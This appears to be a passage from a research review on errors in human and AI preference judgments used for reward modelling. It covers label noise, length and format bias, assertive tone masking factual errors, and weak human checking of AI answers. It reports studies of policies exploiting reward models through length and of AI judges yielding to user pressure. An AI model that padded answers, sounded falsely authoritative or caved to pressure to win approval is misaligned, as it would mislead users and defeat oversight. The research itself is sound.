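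Some researchers estimate label errors with software instead. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* used Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another dataset of human preferences, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer. These percentages are not measured error rates, because a model that predicts the labels badly will conflict with many correct ones.

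### Choice blindness

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked whether annotators would notice if someone swapped their choice after they made it. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness". In the original choice blindness experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and caught only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu had 50 crowdworkers compare 20 pairs of answers each from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page displayed one answer, labeled as the participant's selection, and asked for a justification. On four trials per person, this was the answer they had rejected, shown without an A or B label or a side-by-side view. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had chosen an explanation that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page instead displayed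 an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Some participants who stayed silent had kept track of their choice. Language models sorted the justifications by content, and in 34.5% of swaps the justification still matched the answer the participant had originally chosen. In 21% it matched the substitute, and in 35.5% it was too vague to classify. Nine participants who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

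Wu made the swaps after the participants had chosen, when an ordinary labelling pipeline would already have stored the correct label, so the 91% is not a flip rate. The experiment doesn't measure how often people record the wrong preference or would choose differently if asked again, since a person can have a firm reason for a choice and still not recognize the text a moment later. The result does suggest that annotators are poor at catching labels that have gone wrong in some other way, and that a fluent justification is weak evidence that the label is right. Wu mentions one such error, a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset that went unnoticed for months after release. Fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

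Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models acting as judges. Each model chose an answer and explained why, and the experimenter then calmly thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. Four of the 15 became much easier to mislead when they had given only a letter. DeepSeek-R1's rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Direct pressure was far more effective than the false reminder. The typical model gave in 91.4% of the time when told that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider, which is a systematic error in favour of whatever the user says.

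### Training on deliberately flipped labels

In a third experiment, Wu randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the roughly 160,000 training labels in HH-RLHF, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. One reward model was based on DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and the other on Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion.

The average margin (the reward for the answer people chose minus the reward for the one they rejected) halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The formula predicts that small margins halve at a flip rate of 25% and large ones at lower rates. Gemma's margin halved at a higher rate than predicted, but the formula describes a model that fits unlimited data perfectly, and these models were trained on each comparison only once.

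DeBERTa's accuracy hardly moved at first:

| Labels flipped at random | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Wu warns that developers who monitor only accuracy would miss the damage. They would miss the damage to the margins, but the formula also predicts stable accuracy, since random flips don't change the ranking. In practice, the ranking did suffer some damage. At a 30% flip rate, the model preferred a different answer from the clean model on a fifth of the test pairs. Because accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, about 12% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similarly gradual decline. Replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 84.3% to 75.7%, and replacing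 all of them lowered it to 53.2%.

The flips in Wu's experiment were in addition to errors already in the data. Wu infers a baseline error rate of 10% to 15% from the 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. But if both groups erred independently and equally often, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25% in each group. Wu's participants agreed with the stored labels only 56.1% of the time.

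Which labels were flipped mattered more than how many. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Reversing the clear pairs left most of the signal intact, and DeBERTa changed its preference on 23% of test pairs. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and DeBERTa changed its preference on 40%, almost as many as the 44% when half of all labels were flipped at random. This supports the worry about errors concentrated on hard cases, but the test is much harsher than real annotation, because Wu reversed every label among the closest pairs, while a judge who can't tell two answers apart is right about half the time by luck. The guarantee that Menon and colleagues proved doesn't apply to this test either, since it covers only flip rates below one half.

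Wu then tested how the corrupted reward models would affect an AI system's outputs, using a method called best-of-N. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, a corrupted reward model picked the best of the first N, and the clean reward model scored the pick. With clean labels, choosing from 64 answers raised the score by 0.335. With half of the labels flipped, the gain was essentially zero. The corrupted models' own scores rose with N at every level of corruption, but this would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 numbers is almost always above the highest of two. The clean reward model is not a fully reliable judge, because it learned from the same imperfect labels. Other evidence suggests that flipped labels harm policies more than accuracy figures imply. Xu and colleagues cite a result by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which 10% more flipped labels cut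 a policy's win rate by 30%.

Wu also measured how reward correlated with answer length as more labels were flipped. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped, then fell to 0.15 at 50%, where all the rewards were close together. The rank correlation, which ignores how far apart the rewards are, was highest at 50%, at 0.39. Labels flipped half the time carry no information about what people prefer, including whether they prefer long answers, so the tendency to score longer answers higher at 50% must have come from the network, its training, or chance.

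## Length, format and fluency: errors tied to how an output looks

Random flips push judgments in no particular direction. An answer's appearance can push them consistently one way, and length is the best-studied example, partly because a computer can count words exactly. To include it, replace the bias term in the model of a judgment with a length term:

J = Q + c × L + noise

L is the answer's length, for example in hundreds of words, and c is how much judges add to a score for each unit of length, regardless of quality. If c is 0, judges have no preference for length itself.

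### Taste or merit

Regressing J on L does not give c, because longer answers may really be better. An extra hundred words can supply a missing step or a warning about side effects. Suppose that quality rises by d for each unit of length:

Q = d × L + other merits

where the other merits are unrelated to length. Substituting this into the first equation gives

J = (c + d) × L + other merits + noise

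so the slope of judgments on length is c + d. If c is 0.3 and d is 0.2, the slope is 0.5. A developer who treats the whole slope as bias subtracts 0.5 × L from every judgment, which leaves Q − 0.2 × L + noise. Long answers now score too low, by 0.2 per unit.

Suppose answer A is 2 units longer than answer B and 0.3 worse in other respects. The extra length adds 0.4 of real quality, so A is better by 0.1. The raw judgments favour A by 0.7 on average, which is too much. Removing the whole effect of length makes them favour B by 0.3, even though A is better. Full removal still leaves a smaller error per unit of length (d = 0.2, the real quality that length adds) than no correction (c = 0.3, the bias). If d were larger than c, the correction would do more harm than the bias.

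More judgments only make the estimate of c + d more precise. A sum of 0.5 could reflect a pure taste for length (c = 0.5, d = 0), pure merit (c = 0, d = 0.5) or even a strong taste for padding that makes answers worse (c = 0.7, d = −0.2). To separate c from d, a developer needs gold labels for quality, an experiment that changes only length, or an assumption. Many methods for removing length effects assume that d is 0. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents one such method but acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer.

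### How length gains weight when nobody has a taste for it

A reward model can learn to reward length even if c is 0. Suppose the judges record J = Q + noise. The reward model can measure length, L, exactly, but it can only estimate quality from the text, as M = Q + e. Let Q and L be standardised to a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The error e also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to both.

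Regression chooses a weight a for M and a weight b for L so that the leftover error is uncorrelated with either predictor. That gives two conditions:

a × var(M) + b × cov(M, L) = cov(J, M)

a × cov(M, L) + b × var(L) = cov(J, L)

The variance of M is 1 + 1 = 2. Since the blur is unrelated to length, cov(M, L) is 0.5. The judges' noise is unrelated to everything, so cov(J, M) is 1 and cov(J, L) is 0.5. The conditions become

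2a + 0.5b = 1

0.5a + b = 0.5

The second equation gives b = 0.5 − 0.5a. Substituting this into the first equation gives 1.75a = 0.75, so a is 0.43 and b is 0.29. The true weights are 1 for quality and 0 for length.

If M were the only predictor, its weight would be 0.5, which is ordinary attenuation. Once length is available, it takes over part of the work, because longer answers are better on average and M misses some of what makes them better. For a correlation ρ and a blur variance v, the weights are a = (1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ² + v) and b = ρv/(1 − ρ² + v). With ρ at 0.5, they change as follows:

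| Variance of the blur | Weight on quality reading | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The harder it is to judge quality from the text, the more the reward model relies on length. This is reasonable for answers like those in the training data, where 0.43M + 0.29L is the best available linear prediction of quality. It becomes a mistake when something lengthens answers without improving them, because padding an answer by one standard deviation still raises its reward by 0.29.

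The same arithmetic applies to a person who can't fully check an answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, draw on the lens model from psychology, in which a judge infers hidden qualities from visible cues. Such a judge may give length a weight of 0.29 because it is a sensible guide to thoroughness, even with no preference for long answers. If so, the measured c would be larger for answers that are harder to check.

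It also affects researchers who try to measure a taste for length by controlling for quality. If the true taste, c, is 0.3 and the researcher's quality score is as noisy as M, the regression coefficient on length is 0.3 + 0.29 = 0.59, nearly double c.

### What human judges favour

Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 answers from PRISM, which 1,396 participants had rated on a scale from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each answer, its position on the screen and eleven other features of the text. An answer that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, the largest association of any feature they measured. Lists and headings were associated with an increase of 1.93 points per standard deviation. These effects are small compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst answers to a prompt. In later turns,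 where both answers came from the same model, the length effect was only 1.84 points.

The participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. That could be an illusion, but longer answers may well contain more of both. Some participants wanted the extra text. Simple text-matching rules found requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%, though the rules missed most such requests. People who asked for brevity in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. A preference for detail belongs in d if the target is what the judge would want on reflection, and in c if the target is correctness.

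Another way to measure the tendency is to count how often a rule of choosing the longer answer matches the human choice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Findeis and colleagues (2025), who had a language model apply such a rule. It matched 57.1% of choices in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and 57.7% in PRISM. The technique comes from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which scores written principles by how many of the original choices a language model can reconstruct from them.

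Human choices are hard to predict by any rule, so picking the longer answer is a better rule than it seems when compared with a coin, which would match 50%. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), whole sets of principles reproduced at best 58% to 63% of Arena choices, depending on the language model. Random error also pulls the match rate towards 50%. If one label in five were flipped, a rule that matched 57% of recorded choices would match about 62% of the unflipped ones. These figures don't show whether people like length itself or longer answers are better, since the rule would match just as many choices either way.

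The same ambiguity affects Arena's rankings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) estimated the chatbots' strengths while controlling for length and formatting. According to Lamparth and colleagues, length was a dominant style factor in the votes, and controlling for it reordered the rankings substantially. Because the regression assigns c + d to length, the adjustment should lower a chatbot that ranked high by padding its answers, but it will also lower one that ranked high by explaining things more fully.

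The size of the length effect also varies with the data. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the preferred answers were on average only 2.87 words longer than the rejected ones. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found that people favoured longer answers most often in Hindi, choosing them in 85.6% of relevance comparisons.

The effect of length is also nonlinear. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual comparisons, the preference for longer answers increased with the gap in length but weakened beyond 100 words. *Cheems* (2025), on Chinese reward models, found that people favoured the longer answer at moderate gaps and the shorter one at very large gaps. A correction with a single coefficient c would therefore penalise some answers too much and others too little.

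### What reward models and AI judges favour

Reward models have favoured long answers since the first uses of RLHF on language models. Lamparth and colleagues trace the evidence to the 2020 summarization project. They single out Singhal and colleagues (2024), who identified length as a main way policies exploit their rewards. Optimisation with RLHF directly lengthened the policies' outputs, which could inflate their benchmark scores. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, examined 14 preference datasets and 10 reward models and concluded that the models learn to favour length from human labels.

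Researchers can test a reward model for length bias by comparing its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer with its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) makes this comparison on pairs from RewardBench. It also uses RM-Bench, which varies style more broadly. In RM-Bench's easy pairs the better answer has the more polished style, and in its hard pairs the worse answer does.

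| Reward model | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Better answer more polished | Worse answer more polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX (7 billion) | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| INF (70 billion) | 96.7% | 95.7% | 92.8% | 52.4% |

FsfairX's accuracy is 17 points lower when the better answer is shorter. The other two models do about as well on those pairs as on the rest, so the pairs can't simply be harder. Subtracting a fixed penalty per character raised FsfairX's accuracy on them to 85.1% but lowered its accuracy on the other pairs to 93.5%, which is consistent with some overcorrection.

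All three models fell to roughly chance when the worse answer was more polished, including GRM and INF, which showed almost no length bias in this test. A developer who checked only for length would have missed the problem in those two. Accuracy also varied with exclamation marks. INF's was 97.9% when the better answer had more of them and 90.7% when it had fewer, while FsfairX's was 90.8% and 71.1%. In one example about why leaves change colour, FsfairX slightly preferred a long answer with bold text that invented an "autumn hormone" to a short, correct one.

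In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked answers to medical questions an average of 1.31 places better when the answers were twice as long, after adjustment for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. The analysis did not adjust for medical quality, so the longer answers may have deserved some of their better ranking.

*PRIMEAPE* comes closer to holding quality constant because it uses pairs that human annotators called a tie. When an AI judge picked a winner in such a pair, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favoured length 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured it slightly less. For questions about code, *DeepRepoQA* (2026) found a weak correlation of 0.18 between an answer's length and the difference between AI and human scores, so length explained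 about 3% of the variation in that difference.

Longer answers may sway AI judges because they contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025), a later version of the work by Hu and colleagues, splits a preference into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part that reflects the amount of information. In its experiments, length affected the judges through the second part. A longer answer deserves to be preferred if the extra information is correct and relevant, but a judge that can't tell whether it is correct will also reward invented detail.

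### Changing one feature at a time

The direct way to separate c from d is to change an answer's length without changing its content, so that any change in the judgment comes from c. In practice, length and content are hard to change separately.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how length affects practising attorneys' judgements of legal work. A language model wrote excellent, good and intermediate versions of 30 legal work products. The attorneys chose the better version of a pair 66.9% of the time, but that version was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so they may have been choosing by length. For a second round, the model rewrote the weaker version to reverse the length gap. If the excellent version had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new weaker version would have about 1,400. Twelve attorneys then judged the revised versions of 300 pairs they had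 judged before. The excellent version's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues split the original advantage with a simple model. If substance adds q points to the excellent version's share of wins, and length adds l points when it is the longer version and takes away l when it is the shorter, then

before: 50 + q + l = 70.3

after: 50 + q − l = 43.7

Subtracting gives l = 13.3, and adding gives q = 7.0. Length accounts for about two thirds of the original 20.3-point lead (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 94%).

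This calculation assumes that the rewriting changed only length. The researchers point out that the longer version may contain more useful analysis, so part of l may be merit. Their first round also gives some evidence against a fixed c per word. Attorneys chose the better version 64.0% of the time when the versions differed by less than about 340 words and 65.7% when they differed by more than about 960. They may have reacted to which document was longer rather than how much longer it was.

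Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to keep the content fixed while varying five features (length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness). They built 100 pairs of answers for each feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions instead of using the original, so that any general effect of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

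Averaged over the five features, the correlation with the added feature was −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for a reward model's choices. Reward models chose the padded answer in 60.1% of length pairs. Across all the features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The AI judges also disagreed with people, most of all on length and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. Another possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that weight shifts onto a feature that is measured exactly.

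The length pairs don't hold content entirely fixed either. In the researchers' example, the short answer says that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The padded version also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. A judge may prefer it for the advice about how long to exercise. To rule this out, a researcher could list the claims in each version and keep only pairs whose lists match.

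The attorneys' reaction to longer documents differs from the unenthusiastic response to padding here, but the two results need not conflict. The new legal documents were hundreds of words longer and may have contained real analysis, whereas the padding was mostly redundant and easy to spot in a short answer about exercise. Attorneys may also have taken length as a sign of thoroughness they had no time to check. Gold labels for the legal substance of the longer versions would help decide between these explanations.

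List structure is easier to isolate, because a writer can turn a sentence into a numbered list without adding a fact. Reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. In a sample of the reward models' training data, where content also varied, people chose the structured answer in only 65.5% of pairs where only one answer had a list. The preference for lists therefore seems to be real. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models also favour links, bold text and emojis. A numbered list doesn't make an answer more correct, but it can make instructions easier to follow, so a developer who wants readable answers has less reason to correct for the preference for lists.

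*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* proposes another design, in which developers randomly assign answers to templates that constrain format independently of content. It treats the template as an instrument, meaning a source of variation that affects ratings only by changing quality. A template doesn't meet that condition, because it affects ratings by changing format. Random templates would work better as a direct experiment on format, since content would be the same on average across templates.

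### Fluency

Fluent text is grammatical, coherent and easy to read. Chen and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people rate a message's quality partly by how easy it is to read, regardless of its substance. Their own evidence on AI answers is less direct. In PRISM, answers scored 1.58 points higher for each standard deviation increase on a coherence measure, after adjustment for length and the other features. But that measure counts defects such as text that breaks off, repeated phrases and invented continuations of the dialogue. An answer that breaks off is worse, so people who mark it down aren't making an error. The adjustment also doesn't cover correctness, and a model that repeats itself may get more facts wrong.

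The jargon pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* come closer to an experiment on fluency, because they change how hard an answer is to read while keeping its length roughly the same. When only one answer in the ordinary training data had jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon had a lower correlation with people's choices in the rewritten pairs, which suggests that part of its appeal in ordinary data comes from things that accompany it, such as expertise. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. However, jargon is only one aspect of fluency, and the experiment asked people which answer they preferred, not which they thought was correct.

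These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether fluent writing makes people accept wrong answers. A direct test would need fluent and clumsy versions of both a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, all about equally long and assertive. Researchers could then compare s, the approval rate for correct answers, and f, the approval rate for incorrect answers, across fluent and clumsy writing. Suppose fluency raised s from 0.8 to 0.9 and f from 0.3 to 0.5. Judges would approve more answers of both kinds, but the discrimination gap, s − f, would shrink from 0.5 to 0.4. If fluency raised s and f equally, the gap would stay the same, but fluent systems would still get higher approval rates than clumsy systems with the same share of correct answers.

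## Confidence and trust: judging answers one cannot check

A judge who can't tell whether an answer is correct still has to approve or reject it. The decision may depend on how sure the answer sounds, or on how much the judge trusts the system that wrote it. People use "confidence" for both of these and for the judge's certainty about the verdict, but the three enter the error model in different places.

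Tone is a feature of the output, like length, so approving answers because they sound assertive is a systematic error. Trust is a belief that the judge holds before reading the answer. It affects every answer from the same system, so the error is differential when a developer compares a famous chatbot with an unknown one. The judge's certainty is a property of the judgment and doesn't alter the verdict. It matters when developers use it to decide which judgments to rely on. For example, giving more weight to labels that annotators felt sure about helps only if annotators are right more often when they feel sure.

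### A model of checking and guessing

A small model, meant only as an illustration, separates what judges find out from what they assume. Suppose a judge establishes whether an output is correct with probability k, the verification probability, and then approves it if it is correct and rejects it if it isn't. The rest of the time the judge can't tell, and approves with probability a. Tone and trust can change a, but in this model a is the same for correct and incorrect outputs. Then

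s = k + (1 − k)a

f = (1 − k)a

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives k, so the discrimination gap equals the verification probability. Psychologists use the same equations for memory tests, in which a person either recognises a word or guesses.

Take 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are correct, with k = 0.5 and a = 0.8:

| | Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 600 | 400 |
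| Judge establishes the truth | 300, all approved | 200, none approved |
| Judge can't tell | 300, of which 240 approved | 200, of which 160 approved |
| Approved in total | 540 (s = 0.9) | 160 (f = 0.4) |

The judges approve 700 outputs, and 160 of those are wrong.

If the system adopts a more assertive tone that raises a to 0.9, the judges approve 750 outputs, although the system produces no more correct outputs than before. They would also approve 750 if a stayed at 0.8 and k fell to 0.25, perhaps because the outputs became harder to check. The developer sees the same approval rate in both cases, but 180 of the approved outputs are wrong in the first and 240 in the second. Estimating the number of correct outputs from the approval rate therefore requires separate information about s and f.

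The model leaves out judges who check and reach the wrong conclusion. If a share e of checks go wrong, the gap shrinks from k to k(1 − 2e). When judges check half the time (k = 0.5) and one check in ten goes wrong, the gap is 0.4, which understates how often they check.

Judges may also have useful hunches about outputs they can't verify. Write a₁ for the approval rate of unverified correct outputs and a₀ for that of unverified incorrect ones. The gap is k + (1 − k)(a₁ − a₀). Good hunches make it larger than k, but if wrong answers are more persuasive than right ones, it is smaller than k and can be negative. With k = 0.1, a₁ = 0.7 and a₀ = 0.9, the gap is −0.08, which means judges approve incorrect outputs more often than correct ones.

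Finally, errors can be easier to establish than correctness. One invented citation is enough to reject a legal memo, but approving it properly means checking every citation. Suppose judges recognize a correct output as correct with probability k₁ and an incorrect one as incorrect with probability k₀, and otherwise approve with probability a. The gap in approval rates between correct and incorrect outputs is then (1 − a)k₁ + a·k₀. When a is 0.8, this gap mostly reflects how often judges catch errors.

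### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides factual errors. Five language models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. The models received hidden instructions to write either authoritatively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. Crowdworkers, who were asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each output contained a factual error. The researchers annotated 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

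Leaving out outputs in which a model refused to answer, they found the following rates of factual error:

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, where the researchers found the most. If 24.6% of authoritative outputs had errors and the crowdworkers marked errors in 2.2% of all authoritative outputs, they caught at most 9% of the errors, even if every mark was right. By the same calculation, they caught at most 21% of the errors in outputs written without an instruction about tone and at most 57% in cautious outputs. If an unmarked output counts as approved, f was at least 0.91 for authoritative outputs, 0.79 for those without a tone instruction and 0.43 for cautious ones.

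It is unclear from these figures whether tone changed k or a. Crowdworkers may have checked fewer facts when an output sounded authoritative, which would lower k. But tone could also have changed only a. If k was 0.09 throughout, a values of about 0.93, 0.97 and 1 would produce the crowdworkers' figures in all three rows. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would need to know how often crowdworkers marked errors in outputs that had none.

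The researchers' rates are also imprecise, because each rests on about 60 outputs. Part of the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance, and part could be due to length, since cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers' figures cover about 300 outputs per tone before refusals were excluded, so the threefold drop in marked errors is more reliable. Accuracy is unlikely to explain that drop, since nothing suggests that the authoritative outputs were more accurate.

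In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that a model had written for a different prompt. These outputs were irrelevant but no more likely to contain factual errors, yet the crowdworkers marked them as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that annotators form an overall impression early and let it influence their answers to specific questions. If so, judges who don't check the facts may rely on that impression, and asking about facts separately doesn't fully protect the factual label from errors in it.

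Ratings of assertiveness from one group of crowdworkers also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores from another group. Better answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores.

### Longer explanations and surer wording

A study of explanations comes closer to isolating the effect of presentation, because it kept the answer the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an AI model's answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant judged 40 answers.

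The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about likely mistakes that was missing from the explanations.

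An AUC of 0.59 is low under the verification model. If judges are fully confident in answers they have verified, have no confidence in answers they have refuted, and give all the others the same rating, their AUC is 1 − (1 − k)²/2, which equals 0.59 when k is about 0.09.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording to express low, medium or high certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". They also made the explanation long or short, or left it out, so that only the answer and the statement of certainty remained. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths of these three versions were 115, 34 and 9 words.

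Surer wording and longer explanations both raised people's confidence. But AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so there was no evidence that the extra text helped. In the model, length raised a and did not change k. Because the answer stayed the same, the extra confidence was unwarranted if people were judging correctness.

Wording can also help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system whose expressed certainty matches its internal probability by keeping only the trials in which the two matched. Participants' AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.69 for GPT-3.5, from 0.60 to 0.65 for PaLM 2 and from 0.59 to 0.69 for GPT-4o. The researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high on the same data, which somewhat inflates the result. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC over all possible cut-offs was still 0.65.

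The participants in this simulation did not check any more facts. Their approval of unverified answers became linked to correctness (a₁ > a₀) because they relied on the system's wording, which indicated when an answer was likely to be wrong. This works only while the wording remains an accurate guide, and training on approval may make it less accurate.

Better-founded doubt didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately themselves. Across these experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Doubt alone can be enough for an annotator who only has to approve or reject answers, but not for one who has to write corrections.

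More elaborate presentation can lower approval. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 verdicts by AI judges on compliance tasks in which the evidence against a wrong answer was always visible. Elaborate records of the procedure behind the work made some of the judges confidently reject correct work, but didn't make the judges miss errors. This corresponds to lowering a and leaving k unchanged, so a developer can't assume which way a change in presentation will shift the judgments.

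### Answering when one knows and deferring when one doesn't

Trust becomes more important when an AI system knows more than the people who judge it. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways people can still supervise such a system. In an encouraging early study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model could alone. The participants described strategies such as cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

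Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for part of the gain. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants averaged 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.61 and 5.80. Accuracy in the original data was highest when participants sent no messages.

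This pattern doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But the strategy can be more accurate than either partner alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, and so gets 70% right. An AI model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and defers to the AI on the rest, they get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 85%, right without evaluating any arguments. In the verification model, this person is a judge with k = 0.4 and a = 1.

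The advantage depends on the person knowing some of the answers the AI gets wrong. As the AI improves, its remaining errors may be mostly on questions the person can't answer. If the AI reaches 90% accuracy and the person knows none of the answers it gets wrong, then using their own answers where they know them and deferring on the rest also gives 90%. The person still knows 40% of the answers, but k₀, the chance of catching an error, has fallen to 0.

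What participants already knew and their deference to the model can't explain everything that Bowman and colleagues found. Participants with an AI model also did better than the model alone on questions about long stories that they had no time to read in full. They could hardly have known those answers in advance, and the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy on these questions.

### Two experiments on checking an AI's answers

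Recchia and colleagues then designed an experiment in which prior knowledge would help very little. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In the researchers' earlier tests, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew it was usually but not always right. They first gave their own answer, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without using the internet, and answered again.

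Their accuracy was 55% before the conversation and 71% after it. Accepting GPT-3.5's original answer every time would have given 75%.

Participants were much more accurate when GPT-3.5's original answer was right than when it was wrong. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the original was wrong. The overall accuracy implies that they were right in about 82% of the remaining cases, so they introduced about 100 errors by abandoning correct answers, more than the 72 they corrected.

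If ending up with GPT-3.5's original answer counts as approval, s was about 0.82 and f about 0.63. The gap is about 0.2, so in the verification model k was about 0.2 and a about 0.78. But not all of the 72 corrections came from checking. In 20 cases, GPT-3.5 itself supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The other 12 included slips and lucky guesses.

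*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found similar rates on a different task. Participants saw the two answers that an AI model rated most likely. They adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong, a gap of 16 percentage points. These figures come from 122 questions on which the model's confidence was low, so they describe the cases where a developer would most want a second opinion. Some participants would have chosen the same answer without seeing the suggestion, so the rates don't measure deference alone.

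Recchia and colleagues also measured how far the conversations moved people's beliefs towards GPT-3.5's original answer. The shift would take someone from 50% to 82% confidence in that answer when it was right, and from 50% to 69% when it was wrong. People therefore had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but on average a conversation about a wrong answer still made them believe it more.

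Half of the participants had first read arguments by the AI for both possible answers. They moved less towards GPT-3.5's original answer and did better when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% in the other group, but the researchers found no reliable benefit in their planned test. The finding about wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication.

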